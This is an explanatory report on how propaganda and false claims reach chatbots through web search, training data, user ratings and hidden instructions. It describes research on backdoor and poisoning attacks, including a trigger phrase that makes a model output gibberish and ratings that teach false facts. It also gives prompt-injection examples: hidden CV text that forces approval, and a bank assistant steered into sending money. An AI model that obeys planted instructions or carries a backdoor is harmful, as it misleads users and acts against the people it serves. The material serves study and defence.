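| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Responses | 450 | 416 | 300 |
| Subject of the questions | 15 false claims from Pravda sites | Well-known and obscure false claims | Five broad subjects |
| What the main figure counts | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | Confirming the claim | Citing a Russian state-attributed source |
| Main figure | 33.55% | 5% | 18% |
| Pravda links | In 56 responses | In 34 responses | Two links |

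### Why the figures differ

The 18% is a citation rate, so it can't be compared directly with the other two figures. A chatbot can cite the Russian foreign ministry to report accurately what Russia claims, and it can repeat a falsehood without citing anyone, so a higher citation rate doesn't necessarily mean more false answers.

The 33% and 5% figures are more comparable, but the researchers tested different products with different questions. NewsGuard included smaller services such as Inflection's Pi and You.com, which Alyukov and colleagues left out. Widely debunked claims made up 3 of the 13 prompts in the smaller study, and those should be easier for a chatbot to answer correctly because many reliable pages cover them.

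NewsGuard's average also includes cases in which nobody deceived the user. In a third of its prompts, NewsGuard posed as a bad actor who wanted a falsehood, sometimes adding instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards.

The effect of wording is clearest in ISD's results, because Maristany de las Casas asked about the same subjects in three ways. Neutral questions, such as whether people were committing war crimes in Ukraine, produced Russian state sources in 11% of responses. Slanted questions, such as why NATO hadn't condemned Ukraine's war crimes, produced them in 18%. The rate rose to 24% when a supposed journalist demanded material for one side, such as a list of war crimes committed by Ukrainians.

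This is probably because the platform builds its searches from the user's words, so a search for proof of Ukrainian crimes will find the sites that specialise in alleging them. The effect varied by product. ChatGPT cited Russian state sources nearly three times as often for the most loaded questions as for neutral ones, while Grok's count hardly changed, and Gemini sometimes declined to answer. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), an audit of six chatbots on emerging news, also found "acute fragility under imperfect prompts".

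The choice of language may matter more than ISD's figures suggest. Russian state sources appeared in 12 of 60 responses in Spanish and Italian and in 9 of 60 in French and German, a small difference, but ISD didn't ask anything in Russian. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, tested ten chatbots in seven languages and found that they failed more than half the time in Russian and Chinese.

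The other big choice is how to score answers. NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats a claim and merely urges caution. Alyukov and colleagues asked only whether the chatbot had confirmed the claim, so a hedged answer could pass. They accuse NewsGuard of lumping together claims that chatbots repeated and claims they flagged as disinformation. That seems too strong, because NewsGuard's published rules count an answer as a debunk if it identifies the claim as misinformation. Their complaint that NewsGuard withheld its full set of prompts is harder to dismiss, because outsiders can't repeat the test without them.

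NewsGuard also publishes a "fail rate", which counts refusals and other non-responses as well as false answers. The fail rate was about 52% in the March audit, and NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported 24% for claims from the same network. The two audits probably used different claims, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbots improved.

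Counting non-answers as failures can change what a comparison of chatbots seems to show, because a non-answer is unhelpful but not false. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects sensitive to Beijing.

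### Grooming or data voids?

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain their results better than grooming does. They reason that if the network had groomed the models, its pages would turn up in answers to all kinds of questions. But 14 of the 34 responses with Pravda links came from NewsGuard's very specific prompts, and the other 20 came from prompts based on obscure Pravda stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. None came from prompts about well-known claims. ISD's two links fit the same pattern, since its questions dealt with subjects that thousands of reliable pages cover.

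The pattern counts against one version of the grooming theory, in which the volume of propaganda has changed what chatbots say about the war in general. It doesn't rule out grooming through web search. Planted pages do best in data voids, so successful grooming through search would also show up mostly in answers to obscure questions. Both explanations could apply to the same page, which might have been published to influence chatbots and then reached an answer because of a data void.

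Propagandists can also create the void themselves by inventing an event. In August 2025 NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The claim came from Storm-1516. Mediafax's *Cele mai populare 10 chatbot-uri cu inteligență artificială furnizează utilizatorilor informații false* describes the fake report behind it, which copied the style of a Romanian news channel and used an AI-generated imitation of Grosu's voice. Six chatbots repeated the claim as fact, and several of them pointed to Pravda sites.

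The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people may create some data voids artificially. In *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, also blames data voids.

No study has decisively tested either explanation. Alyukov and colleagues couldn't fully rule out hallucination, though it is unlikely because different chatbots gave the same false answers and none made up web addresses. All of these audits examined only the chatbots' answers, so it is hard to tell whether a chatbot retrieved a claim from the web or learned it in training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) does, however, offer early evidence of such propaganda in training data.

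### Did chatbots get worse?

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that the leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. The audits cover many kinds of false claims, not just Russian ones. NewsGuard blames web search, which gave the chatbots access to unreliable pages as well as current news.

The same figures can support a more favourable reading. In August 2024 the chatbots gave no answer 31% of the time, and by August 2025 they always answered. Since every response is either a falsehood, a debunk or a non-answer, the share of debunks must have risen from 51% to 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) likewise reported that the changes had made the chatbots more accurate for some prompts. Among the questions the chatbots did answer, the share of false answers rose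 from about 26% to 35%, which is far from a doubling.

It's not even clear that there was a trend. NewsGuard audited chatbots monthly in 2025, and the results moved a great deal between one month and the next:

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

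The June figures come from NewsGuard (2025) and the July ones from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The false-claim rate rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as the headline rise over a whole year. Companies may have changed their products in that month, but NewsGuard also chose new claims each time. In June these included rumours about the war between Israel and Iran, which had spread before chatbots could find reliable reporting.

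NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten claims and reported a rate of just over 28% for January 2026. NewsGuard audited the same chatbots in May 2026, but its public summary gives no overall rate. The 33% from the Pravda audit is within the range of all these results, so that network's claims don't appear to be unusually successful.

### What thirty prompts can show

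In August 2025 NewsGuard named the chatbots behind its scores for the first time. Claude repeated false claims 10% of the time, Gemini 17%, ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot 40%, Perplexity 47% and Inflection's Pi 57%. Each score rests on only 30 responses, so the ranking is only a rough guide. NewsGuard tested ten false claims with three styles of prompt, which means Claude's 10% is 3 responses and ChatGPT's 40% is 12.

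With so few responses, luck matters. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. One standard method, the Wilson interval, calculates it from the observed share *p*, the number of responses *n* and a constant *z*, which is 1.96 for 95%:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For Claude, *p* is 0.10 and *n* is 30. The formula gives a midpoint of 14.5% and a margin of 11 points, so the interval runs from about 3% to 26%. For ChatGPT it runs from about 25% to 58%. The difference between the two is probably not due to chance, especially as both chatbots faced the same claims. But Claude's three false responses and Gemini's five are too close to rank, and so are ChatGPT's 12 and Perplexity's 14.

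The true uncertainty is larger, because the formula treats the 30 responses as independent, and responses to three prompts about the same false claim aren't. If a chatbot retrieves a fake report about Igor Grosu for one prompt, it may well retrieve it for the other two. If all three prompts about a claim always gave the same result, NewsGuard would in effect have only ten observations per chatbot. The interval would then run from about 2% to 40% for a 10% score, and from about 17% to 69% for a 40% score. The true uncertainty lies somewhere between this extreme case and the original calculation.

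Testing more chatbots doesn't make up for testing only ten claims. The overall rate of 35% comes from 300 responses, but they all concern those ten claims, so one unusually convincing fake can raise every chatbot's rate at once. This may account for much of the change in the rate from month to month.

Repeating a question can also change the answer. In October 2023 tests, Makhortykh and colleagues found that separate sessions of the same chatbot could differ in accuracy more than half the time. By April 2025 the chatbots were steadier. Alyukov and colleagues found that repeated answers differed on whether they supported a false claim in 3–4% of cases for ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok, and in 17% for Gemini. Repeating the sessions makes the results for each prompt more dependable, but the study used only 13 prompts.

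### Chatbots compared with ordinary search

None of these audits measured how people would have fared without a chatbot. NPR, the American public broadcaster, investigated this with NewsGuard in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026). They took 15 false narratives that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025 and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. In mid-July they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

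The chatbots debunked the false narratives about three-quarters of the time, which NPR described as surprisingly good. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, every chatbot corrected the false premise. But NewsGuard had already recorded a 75% debunk rate in July 2025, using harder prompts that included attempts to extract misinformation, so the chatbots haven't necessarily improved. NPR's verdict is more favourable partly because NPR compared the chatbots with search engines.

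NPR counted a response as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta's chatbot did not meet this standard when it attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The chatbot's caveat that it had found no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph.

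NPR counted only complete failures when it compared chatbots with search engines. A chatbot failed if nothing in its answer challenged the claim, and a page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the claim uncritically. The chatbots failed less often, even though this test is generous to search engines. One good link is enough for a page to pass, and the user still has to click on it.

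The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's debunked most of the narratives, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Users may not have chosen to consult an AI system when they see these summaries, and NPR found that the summaries seldom included the caveats that chatbots sometimes offer.

Propaganda sites appeared among the sources about as often in AI answers as in search results. For Claude, state-aligned sources appeared more often in failed answers than in successful ones. This suggests that such pages can make an answer fail, though the questions that lead to them may just be harder. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that his unpublished work also supports the data-void explanation, with more inaccurate answers where doubtful sources are common and reliable ones are scarce.

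Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. The same is true of every audit described here, because researchers choose known false claims that propagandists have pushed. The audits' rates apply to people who ask about such claims, and the companies haven't published figures on how many people do.

Bing's poor result also rests on a small sample. NPR had at most 14 summaries to judge, because they appeared for fewer than half of the 30 questions. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions whose summaries had gone wrong, Bing stopped producing summaries for them.

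## Can false claims be planted in a model's training data?

Researchers have planted false claims in the training data of models they trained themselves. It is much less certain that anyone has done this to a commercial chatbot. Russian propaganda is in a web archive that many developers train on, and a large Meta model can reproduce one piece of that propaganda. But nobody has publicly traced a commercial chatbot's false answer to a page that somebody planted for training.

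An attacker would have good reasons to plant false claims in training data. A chatbot can repeat a claim its model has learned even when it doesn't search the web, and the claim comes with no citation for the user to check. Blocking a website keeps its pages out of search results, but it doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them.

### From web page to model

Suppose an attacker wants future models to learn the false claim that the Tarnholm ferry runs on Sundays. First, a crawler (a program that collects web pages) has to find the attacker's page. Many developers, especially outside the largest companies, rely on Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly releases each contain roughly 2 billion pages, according to DFRLab. The attacker can help the crawler by listing every page in a sitemap, as the English-language Pravda site does. But Common Crawl's crawler saves only a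 page's raw code and doesn't run scripts, so if the false timetable loads through a script, the archived page will be empty.

Next, developers filter the text. They remove duplicates and low-quality pages, which may exclude a site that copies other people's articles. But FineWeb, a public collection of filtered text from Common Crawl, removes duplicates only within each crawl, so a page saved in ten crawls can appear ten times. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb, but only 58 million remained after they removed repeats across crawls. Some developers also filter by source or subject. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filter Russian state propaganda out of their data and knew of no earlier model trained that way.

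Training adjusts the model's parameters to predict the text of the pages that remain. A sentence that appears once among trillions of tokens may have little effect on them. The company then trains the model further on example conversations and people's ratings so that it behaves like an assistant. This post-training can weaken or hide what the model learned earlier. Even if the false timetable survives, the platform may search the web when somebody asks about Sundays and answer from the ferry company's real timetable.

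### What DFRLab found in Common Crawl

In an April 2026 audit, DFRLab checked whether the Common Crawl archive contained propaganda and whether a model had memorised it. By November 2025, the archive held about 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site, up from 37 a year earlier.

For the memory test, DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open-weight Meta model with 405 billion parameters. "Base" means that the model hasn't had post-training, so it continues whatever text it receives. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of a known article and compared its continuation with the original. They tested older material from other operations instead of the Pravda pages, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and the Pravda network published most of its articles after that.

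| Material | What Common Crawl held | Could the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Mostly too recent to test |
| RT article on "biolabs" | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger's news site | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | No |
| Glassbridge news pages | Pages with no article text | No |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | Yes, in the examples given |

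The RT article, from January 2023, promoted a false Kremlin claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. A model is very unlikely to reproduce an article almost word for word by chance, so the text was almost certainly in Meta's training data, though it may have come from a copy on another website rather than from Common Crawl. A model that can reproduce an article won't necessarily repeat its claims when someone asks a factual question. DFRLab doesn't report testing whether a chatbot built on this model would tell a user that the laboratories existed.

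DFRLab concludes from the failure of Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, that being in the crawl doesn't guarantee being in the training data. However, the test detects only text that a model can recite, so Meta may have trained on some of Doppelgänger's pages without the model memorising them.

Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that spread state media content under other names, failed because its news pages load their text through scripts and Common Crawl saved the pages without it. The paid press releases on the same sites don't load this way, and the model could reproduce one from China Global Television Network about its documentary on the Iraq War. The model may have learned it elsewhere, though, since press releases usually appear on many sites at once.

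DFRLab's evidence indicates that Pravda pages are available to developers who use Common Crawl, and that at least one article of Russian state propaganda got into one model. DFRLab estimates that this model is about two generations behind the leading ones. Its claim that training data "has already been compromised" is broader than this evidence supports.

### What 250 documents can do

DFRLab also wrote that 250 malicious documents are enough to compromise the answers of very large models. This figure comes from research that Anthropic published in October 2025 with two British bodies, the Alan Turing Institute and the government's AI Security Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) taught models to write gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared. They did not plant a false belief, although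 people often cite the figure as if they had.

This kind of attack is called a backdoor because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data and trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They repeated each combination three times and trained some of the smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text, for a total of 72 models.

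The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. It rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The larger models didn't need more poison, which was surprising because earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. That would make the largest models very expensive to poison. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, a share over 20 times as large, yet the attack worked about equally well on both models.

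There is good reason to doubt that the same number of planted pages would instil a false belief. The trigger was a rare phrase, so the clean text contained little about what should follow it, and adding more clean text did little to weaken the effect. A false claim about a vaccine is different, because a larger training set also contains more pages that contradict it, so the number of planted pages might have to grow too. Souly and colleagues didn't test this.

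Their other experiments also used triggers. One made a model switch from English to German. Another retrained a finished chatbot model to obey harmful requests when the trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, so DFRLab's claim that only a full retraining can fix a poisoned model may be too pessimistic.

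The researchers wrote that they hadn't demonstrated a complete attack, since they didn't check whether a backdoor planted at the start of training would survive realistic post-training. In its account of the study, Anthropic called the planted behaviours "low-stakes" and said it was unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models. The model in DFRLab's audit has 31 times as many parameters as the largest one in this study.

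Anthropic also pointed out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into the training data, not producing enough documents. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make it longer. Wikipedia may offer a way in, because many developers train on it. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training collection. That is a far larger share than 250 documents would be, but the estimate describes what might be possible, not an attack that has happened.

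Security specialists would call gibberish answers an availability problem more than an integrity problem. Users can see at once that something is wrong. Planted falsehoods are harder to notice, and other researchers have directly tested planting them.

### Experiments that planted falsehoods

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular training dataset. When they replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. The attack used no trigger, so an ordinary question could bring out the false material.

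In an experiment described in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, researchers replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 articles that cost US$5 to generate, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. The effect was modest, and most of what the model wrote was no more harmful than before. The researchers edited their own copy of the training data, so their articles bypassed the crawling and filtering that a real attacker's pages would have to get through.

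The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the standard tests for medical language models, so a developer who relied on those tests wouldn't notice the attack. The tests cover a wide range of medicine, and a falsehood about one subject barely affects the average score.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) studied what models do with a falsehood after learning it. The researchers further trained eight finished models on text that named the wrong capital for certain countries, with 1,000 false statements per country. The models then assigned the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 96–100% of cases.

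The models then played a guessing game. Each model saw eight cities and answered seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital was among a particular four of them. A fixed rule turned the answers into a choice of city. The false capital was chosen only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on the truth. A model can evidently prefer a false answer when asked directly and still not rely on it much elsewhere. But overall accuracy in the game fell in all eight models, by as much as 26 points, partly because muddled answers led to a city that was neither the true capital nor the planted one.

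The second half of the study used real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, 183 people had faced some form of legal action, and police had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on the false posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, and ran each condition three times. They then made 12 requests for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

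After training on the false posts, the model said in 15 of 36 answers that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Most of these answers were to requests that didn't mention arson. The results varied between the three runs, with 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12. The model often repeated the story without the inflated figure of "183", so checking only for that number would have missed much of the effect.

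The posts made up 1.76% of the text in this short extra round of training, 1,760 times the share in Alber and colleagues' attack. The result shows that ordinary social media posts can teach a model a false story, but it is weak evidence about whether a few posts scattered through a full training set would do the same.

| | Souly and colleagues | Alber and colleagues | Tian and Rizoiu (bushfires) |
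|---|---|---|---|
| What the training text taught | Gibberish after a trigger | False medical claims | A false story about arson arrests |
| Share of the training text | 0.00016% for the largest model | 0.001% | 1.76% of a short extra round |
| Main result | Worked at all four model sizes | More medical errors | 15 of 36 answers repeated the story |

*Believe It or Not* (2025) tested whether a model would learn to distrust a document that looks false. The test added a notice to each training document that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked, the models could easily tell that these documents were untrustworthy, but training on them still changed what the models believed. The notices weakened the effect only for egregious claims.

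The damage is also hard to undo. When Tian and Rizoiu trained their poisoned models on the correct information, the models gave the right capital again, but their choices in the game didn't fully recover.

### Forty thousand pages in two billion

Even if all 40,000 Pravda pages were in a single crawl of 2 billion pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it (40,000 ÷ 2,000,000,000). The real share of any one crawl is probably smaller, because the pages accumulated over time.

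Although this is twice the 0.001% in the medical attack, it does not show that the network has published enough to poison a model, because the first figure is a share of pages and the second is a share of tokens. More importantly, Alber and colleagues put all their poison into one field, whereas the Pravda pages are spread over everything the network covers.

The share of false pages among those on the same subject is more informative than their share of all the training data. When a model writes about the Tarnholm ferry, it relies mostly on what it learned from pages about that ferry or similar ones. Suppose the training data contains 12 honest pages that mention the timetable and 3 false ones, so 20% of the pages on the timetable are false. If the developer adds another billion pages about football and cooking, the false pages become a much smaller part of the training data, but they are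 still 20% of the pages on the timetable.

The same calculation works for propaganda. Suppose 200 of the 40,000 Pravda pages repeat an allegation about a laboratory in Armenia. They would be 0.00001% of the crawl, but if only 50 other pages mention the laboratory, they would be 80% of the pages about it. For a subject with 100,000 honest pages, the same 200 would be about 0.2%. The shortage of other pages about the laboratory is a data void like the one in search results, but in the training data.

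The sum is a simplification, because a model's answer may also depend on how often a page repeats a claim, how closely the wording matches the question, and what the model has learned about related subjects. But the sum still shows why a total for the whole crawl is a poor measure of the danger.

Language can create the same imbalance. Li and colleagues measured how much of FineWeb comes from state media, which they define as any outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, from RT to the BBC. FineWeb is already filtered, so these pages got past at least one developer's filters. State media made up 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 17.8% of Uyghur pages. These figures include broadcasters from several countries, so they don't measure any one government's propaganda, but they show that a few governments can supply a large part of a model's training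 text in a small language.

The honest share can also shrink without any action by propagandists. Among English-language state-media pages, the proportion from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The recent jump happened mainly because independent publishers began blocking crawlers. The figures depend on how one classifies the outlets. The US agency that runs Voice of America counts as controlled in the 2025 list but as independent in earlier ones. With the 2022 list, the proportion still rises from 33% to 82%.

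Li and colleagues found 8.26 million English pages from openly Russian state outlets, about 200 times as many as the 40,000 from the Pravda network. The larger figure covers 12 years and includes repeated copies, so the comparison is rough. Still, a model trained on this data would be exposed to the Kremlin's views mostly through RT and similar outlets.

Ordinary state media may already affect commercial models. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found Chinese state-coordinated material in multilingual training data. According to Li and colleagues' summary, further training on such material made models more favourable to the Chinese government. Waight and Yang's team also found that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more positively in Chinese than in English.

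The experiment is good evidence that state media can shift a model's answers. The comparison of languages is weaker evidence, because Chinese and English texts differ in many ways besides the amount of state media, and the companies' training data isn't public. A favourable answer also isn't necessarily false. The Chinese government didn't need to target language models to influence them, since it already controls much of what people publish in Chinese.

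The team questioned the models in 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, later repeated the memory tests on newer models and found that they completed phrases from state-coordinated media substantially more often. The newer models also seem to have memorised more of the ordinary web text he used for comparison, so they may simply have memorised more of everything. Even so, his result makes it harder to dismiss DFRLab's finding on the grounds that its model was old.

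### Poisoning through users' ratings

An attacker doesn't need a website to plant false claims if the company trains on its users' ratings. Many chatbots let people mark a reply as good or bad, and companies periodically use these ratings to update their models. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user with no special access could teach a model false facts this way.

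An attacker who rates the model's replies can't write the training text directly, because the ratings apply only to what the model itself says. The attacker has to get the model to make the false statement some of the time, and then rate those replies highly. When the company trains on the ratings, the model becomes more likely to make the false statement. If the attack works, other people also get it when they ask an ordinary question on the subject.

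The researchers simulated this with an open-weight model of 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 2,000 ratings, 10% of them malicious, then asked it to choose between a true and a false statement. About an imaginary animal, it chose the false statement 65% of the time, up from 5% before the attack. For fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. Even 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones gave a rate of 73%. As in the 250-document study, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

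These results come from asking the model to pick between two statements, which people seldom ask a chatbot to do. When the researchers asked open questions, the attack on facts mostly failed. With up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40% of them malicious, the model reverted to its original answers. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them malicious, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. A company might well notice 5,000 malicious ratings that all promote the same claim.

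The researchers didn't attack a commercial system, but they found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, could be led to produce the false statement in 43% of replies, so the first step works on at least one commercial model. What happens next depends on how the company selects and checks its ratings, which outsiders can't see.

### Activists who want to poison AI

Some people now try to poison training data as a protest. They hope to feed future models so much misleading or corrupted material that the models become less useful, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (August 2026). AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that a Reddit group devoted to the idea, started in January, had 46,000 followers by August. The group's size is not evidence that the poisoning works.

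According to AdNews, activists posted a made-up story online that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026, and the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated it for a time. AdNews wrote that the language model had "absorbed" the story, but the search engine more likely retrieved the posts. The false answer had appeared and apparently gone by 19 August, when the article came out, and a company would normally need longer than that to collect new text, train a model on it and correct the mistake. If so, the activists did what Thomas Germain did with his hot-dog article, and their success is not evidence that false claims can be planted in training data.

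Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that such attacks are "pretty effective" and compared them to the work brands do to appear in AI answers. The comparison also suggests retrieval, because most of the evidence for such marketing comes from there. The article includes no measurements of any effect on a trained model.

The attack in the 250-document study would do little for the activists who want to make models worse, because the model produces gibberish only when its input contains the trigger, which ordinary users would never type. Anthropic suggests a more limited use, in which someone puts the trigger on a website so that a model produces nonsense whenever it retrieves a page from there. That might keep a chatbot from using the site, but it wouldn't damage the chatbot's other answers.

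Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its content is clearly satire. A model might still learn it as fact during training. The results in *Believe It or Not* suggest that a model is most likely to discount an outlandish story, such as the president's rabies, when something marks it as false, and that a dull, plausible lie would be more likely to succeed.

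## Can a hidden instruction or an altered setting make a chatbot mislead its user?

An attacker who plants false claims in web pages or training data has to hope that the model will accept them. The attacker can instead give the model an instruction by putting it in a web page, in the notes a chatbot keeps about a user, or in the system prompt.

The evidence is strongest for the system prompt. In one experiment, instructions in the system prompt made four of five leading models give false health answers every time. xAI also attributed several hours of off-topic political claims from its chatbot, Grok, in May 2025 to a changed system prompt. There is good evidence that people try to plant hidden instructions in web pages and chatbot memory, but little evidence of how many users have received a false answer as a result.

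### Why models confuse text with instructions

A language model receives its instructions and the web pages it reads as one stretch of text. Developers can put markers between the parts and train the model to follow instructions only in certain parts. This makes the model less likely to treat a sentence in a web page as an instruction, but nothing in the model prevents it from doing so.

NIST's catalogue compares this weakness with SQL injection, but in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C calls the comparison dangerous. Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from what a visitor types into a form, so the database never runs the visitor's text. David C worries that developers will expect a similar fix for language models. None exists,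 because a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

A language model has no separate channel for instructions, and telephone networks once had a similar problem. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that AT&T's lines carried voices and control signals together, so a caller could operate the switches by whistling. A new system, standard by the 1980s, fixed this by sending the control signals over a separate channel.

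Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness through text that a third party wrote. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), which credits Greshake and colleagues with an early demonstration in 2023, describes it as a mismatch of authority. Unlike the user, the writer of a web page has no right to direct the chatbot, but the writer's text can direct it anyway once the model reads it.

David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has added hidden text to their CV, instructing the model to approve it. If the model follows the instruction, the recruiter gets a false assessment without seeing the text that caused it.

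Unlike a page that merely states a falsehood, such as Thomas Germain's hot-dog article, a page with a hidden instruction doesn't have to be about the subject of the false answer. A page about Tarnholm's seabirds could contain an instruction to announce Sunday sailings, and a birdwatcher who asked about puffins might get the false timetable along with a citation to an accurate page about puffins. This would work only if the platform retrieved the page and the model followed the instruction.

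Models may distinguish data from instructions better than David C's account suggests. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, could tell instructions from data even when the content and format changed. The same models still sometimes obeyed planted commands, so a model can apparently register that a command comes from a document and carry it out anyway. When the researchers altered the internal activity at certain points, attacks succeeded less often, but the alterations that worked for one channel of incoming text worked poorly for others.

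### How common are hidden instructions?

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and Acharya (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at language models. They confirmed about 15,300 instances on 11,700 pages, or roughly one address in 100,000. Most of the instances follow a few templates that recur across sites.

About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the code. Page styling hid many of the rest. A person who opened one of these pages to check a chatbot's source would usually see nothing wrong.

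Some website owners in this count presumably just want to hinder automated systems, not spread falsehoods. Khodayari and Acharya describe a growing tension between websites and the automated systems that use them. The count may also include instructions that had no effect, since a hidden instruction does nothing until a model reads and follows it. But unlike OWASP's incident data, the count doesn't depend on victims noticing an attack.

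*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites two sets of laboratory tests, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, in which attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time across leading models. Both sets of tests date from 2024, and newer models may be less vulnerable.

Both also tested agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out tasks with tools such as email. An attack succeeded when the agent took an action the attacker wanted. Getting a chatbot to give a false answer might be easier, because the model only has to write a sentence, or harder, because other retrieved pages may contradict it. The 60% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often a hidden instruction would misinform someone who asks a chatbot a question.

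### Can developers fix the flaw?

The NCSC doubts that this flaw can be fixed completely. In 2023 it warned that, according to research, a language model "inherently cannot distinguish" an instruction from the data that comes with it. The Record's *UK cyber agency warns of potentially fundamental flaw in AI technology* describes the NCSC's example of a bank whose assistant reads a customer's transactions. An attacker sends the customer a transaction request with an instruction hidden in the reference field, and the assistant sends the customer's money to the attacker.

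David C's 2025 article is the NCSC's fullest statement on the question. He thinks prompt injection may well never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. Developers can try to detect malicious text, mark which parts of the input are data, or train the model to prioritise its real instructions. In his view, all of these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. They can reduce the risk, but he tells readers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

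CyberScoop reported this as a warning that the problem is impossible to eliminate. That is stronger than David C's main conclusion, though he also writes that security teams must treat prompt injection as a risk that no product can fully remove. His argument concerns current language models and doesn't rule out a future model with a real boundary.

He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has special permissions and can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Since developers can't make the model immune to trickery, they should limit what it can do.

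This advice suits the bank's assistant, because the bank can prevent it from sending money. The advice offers less protection against misinformation, because a chatbot misleads people through its ordinary answers, and a developer can't take away its ability to answer.

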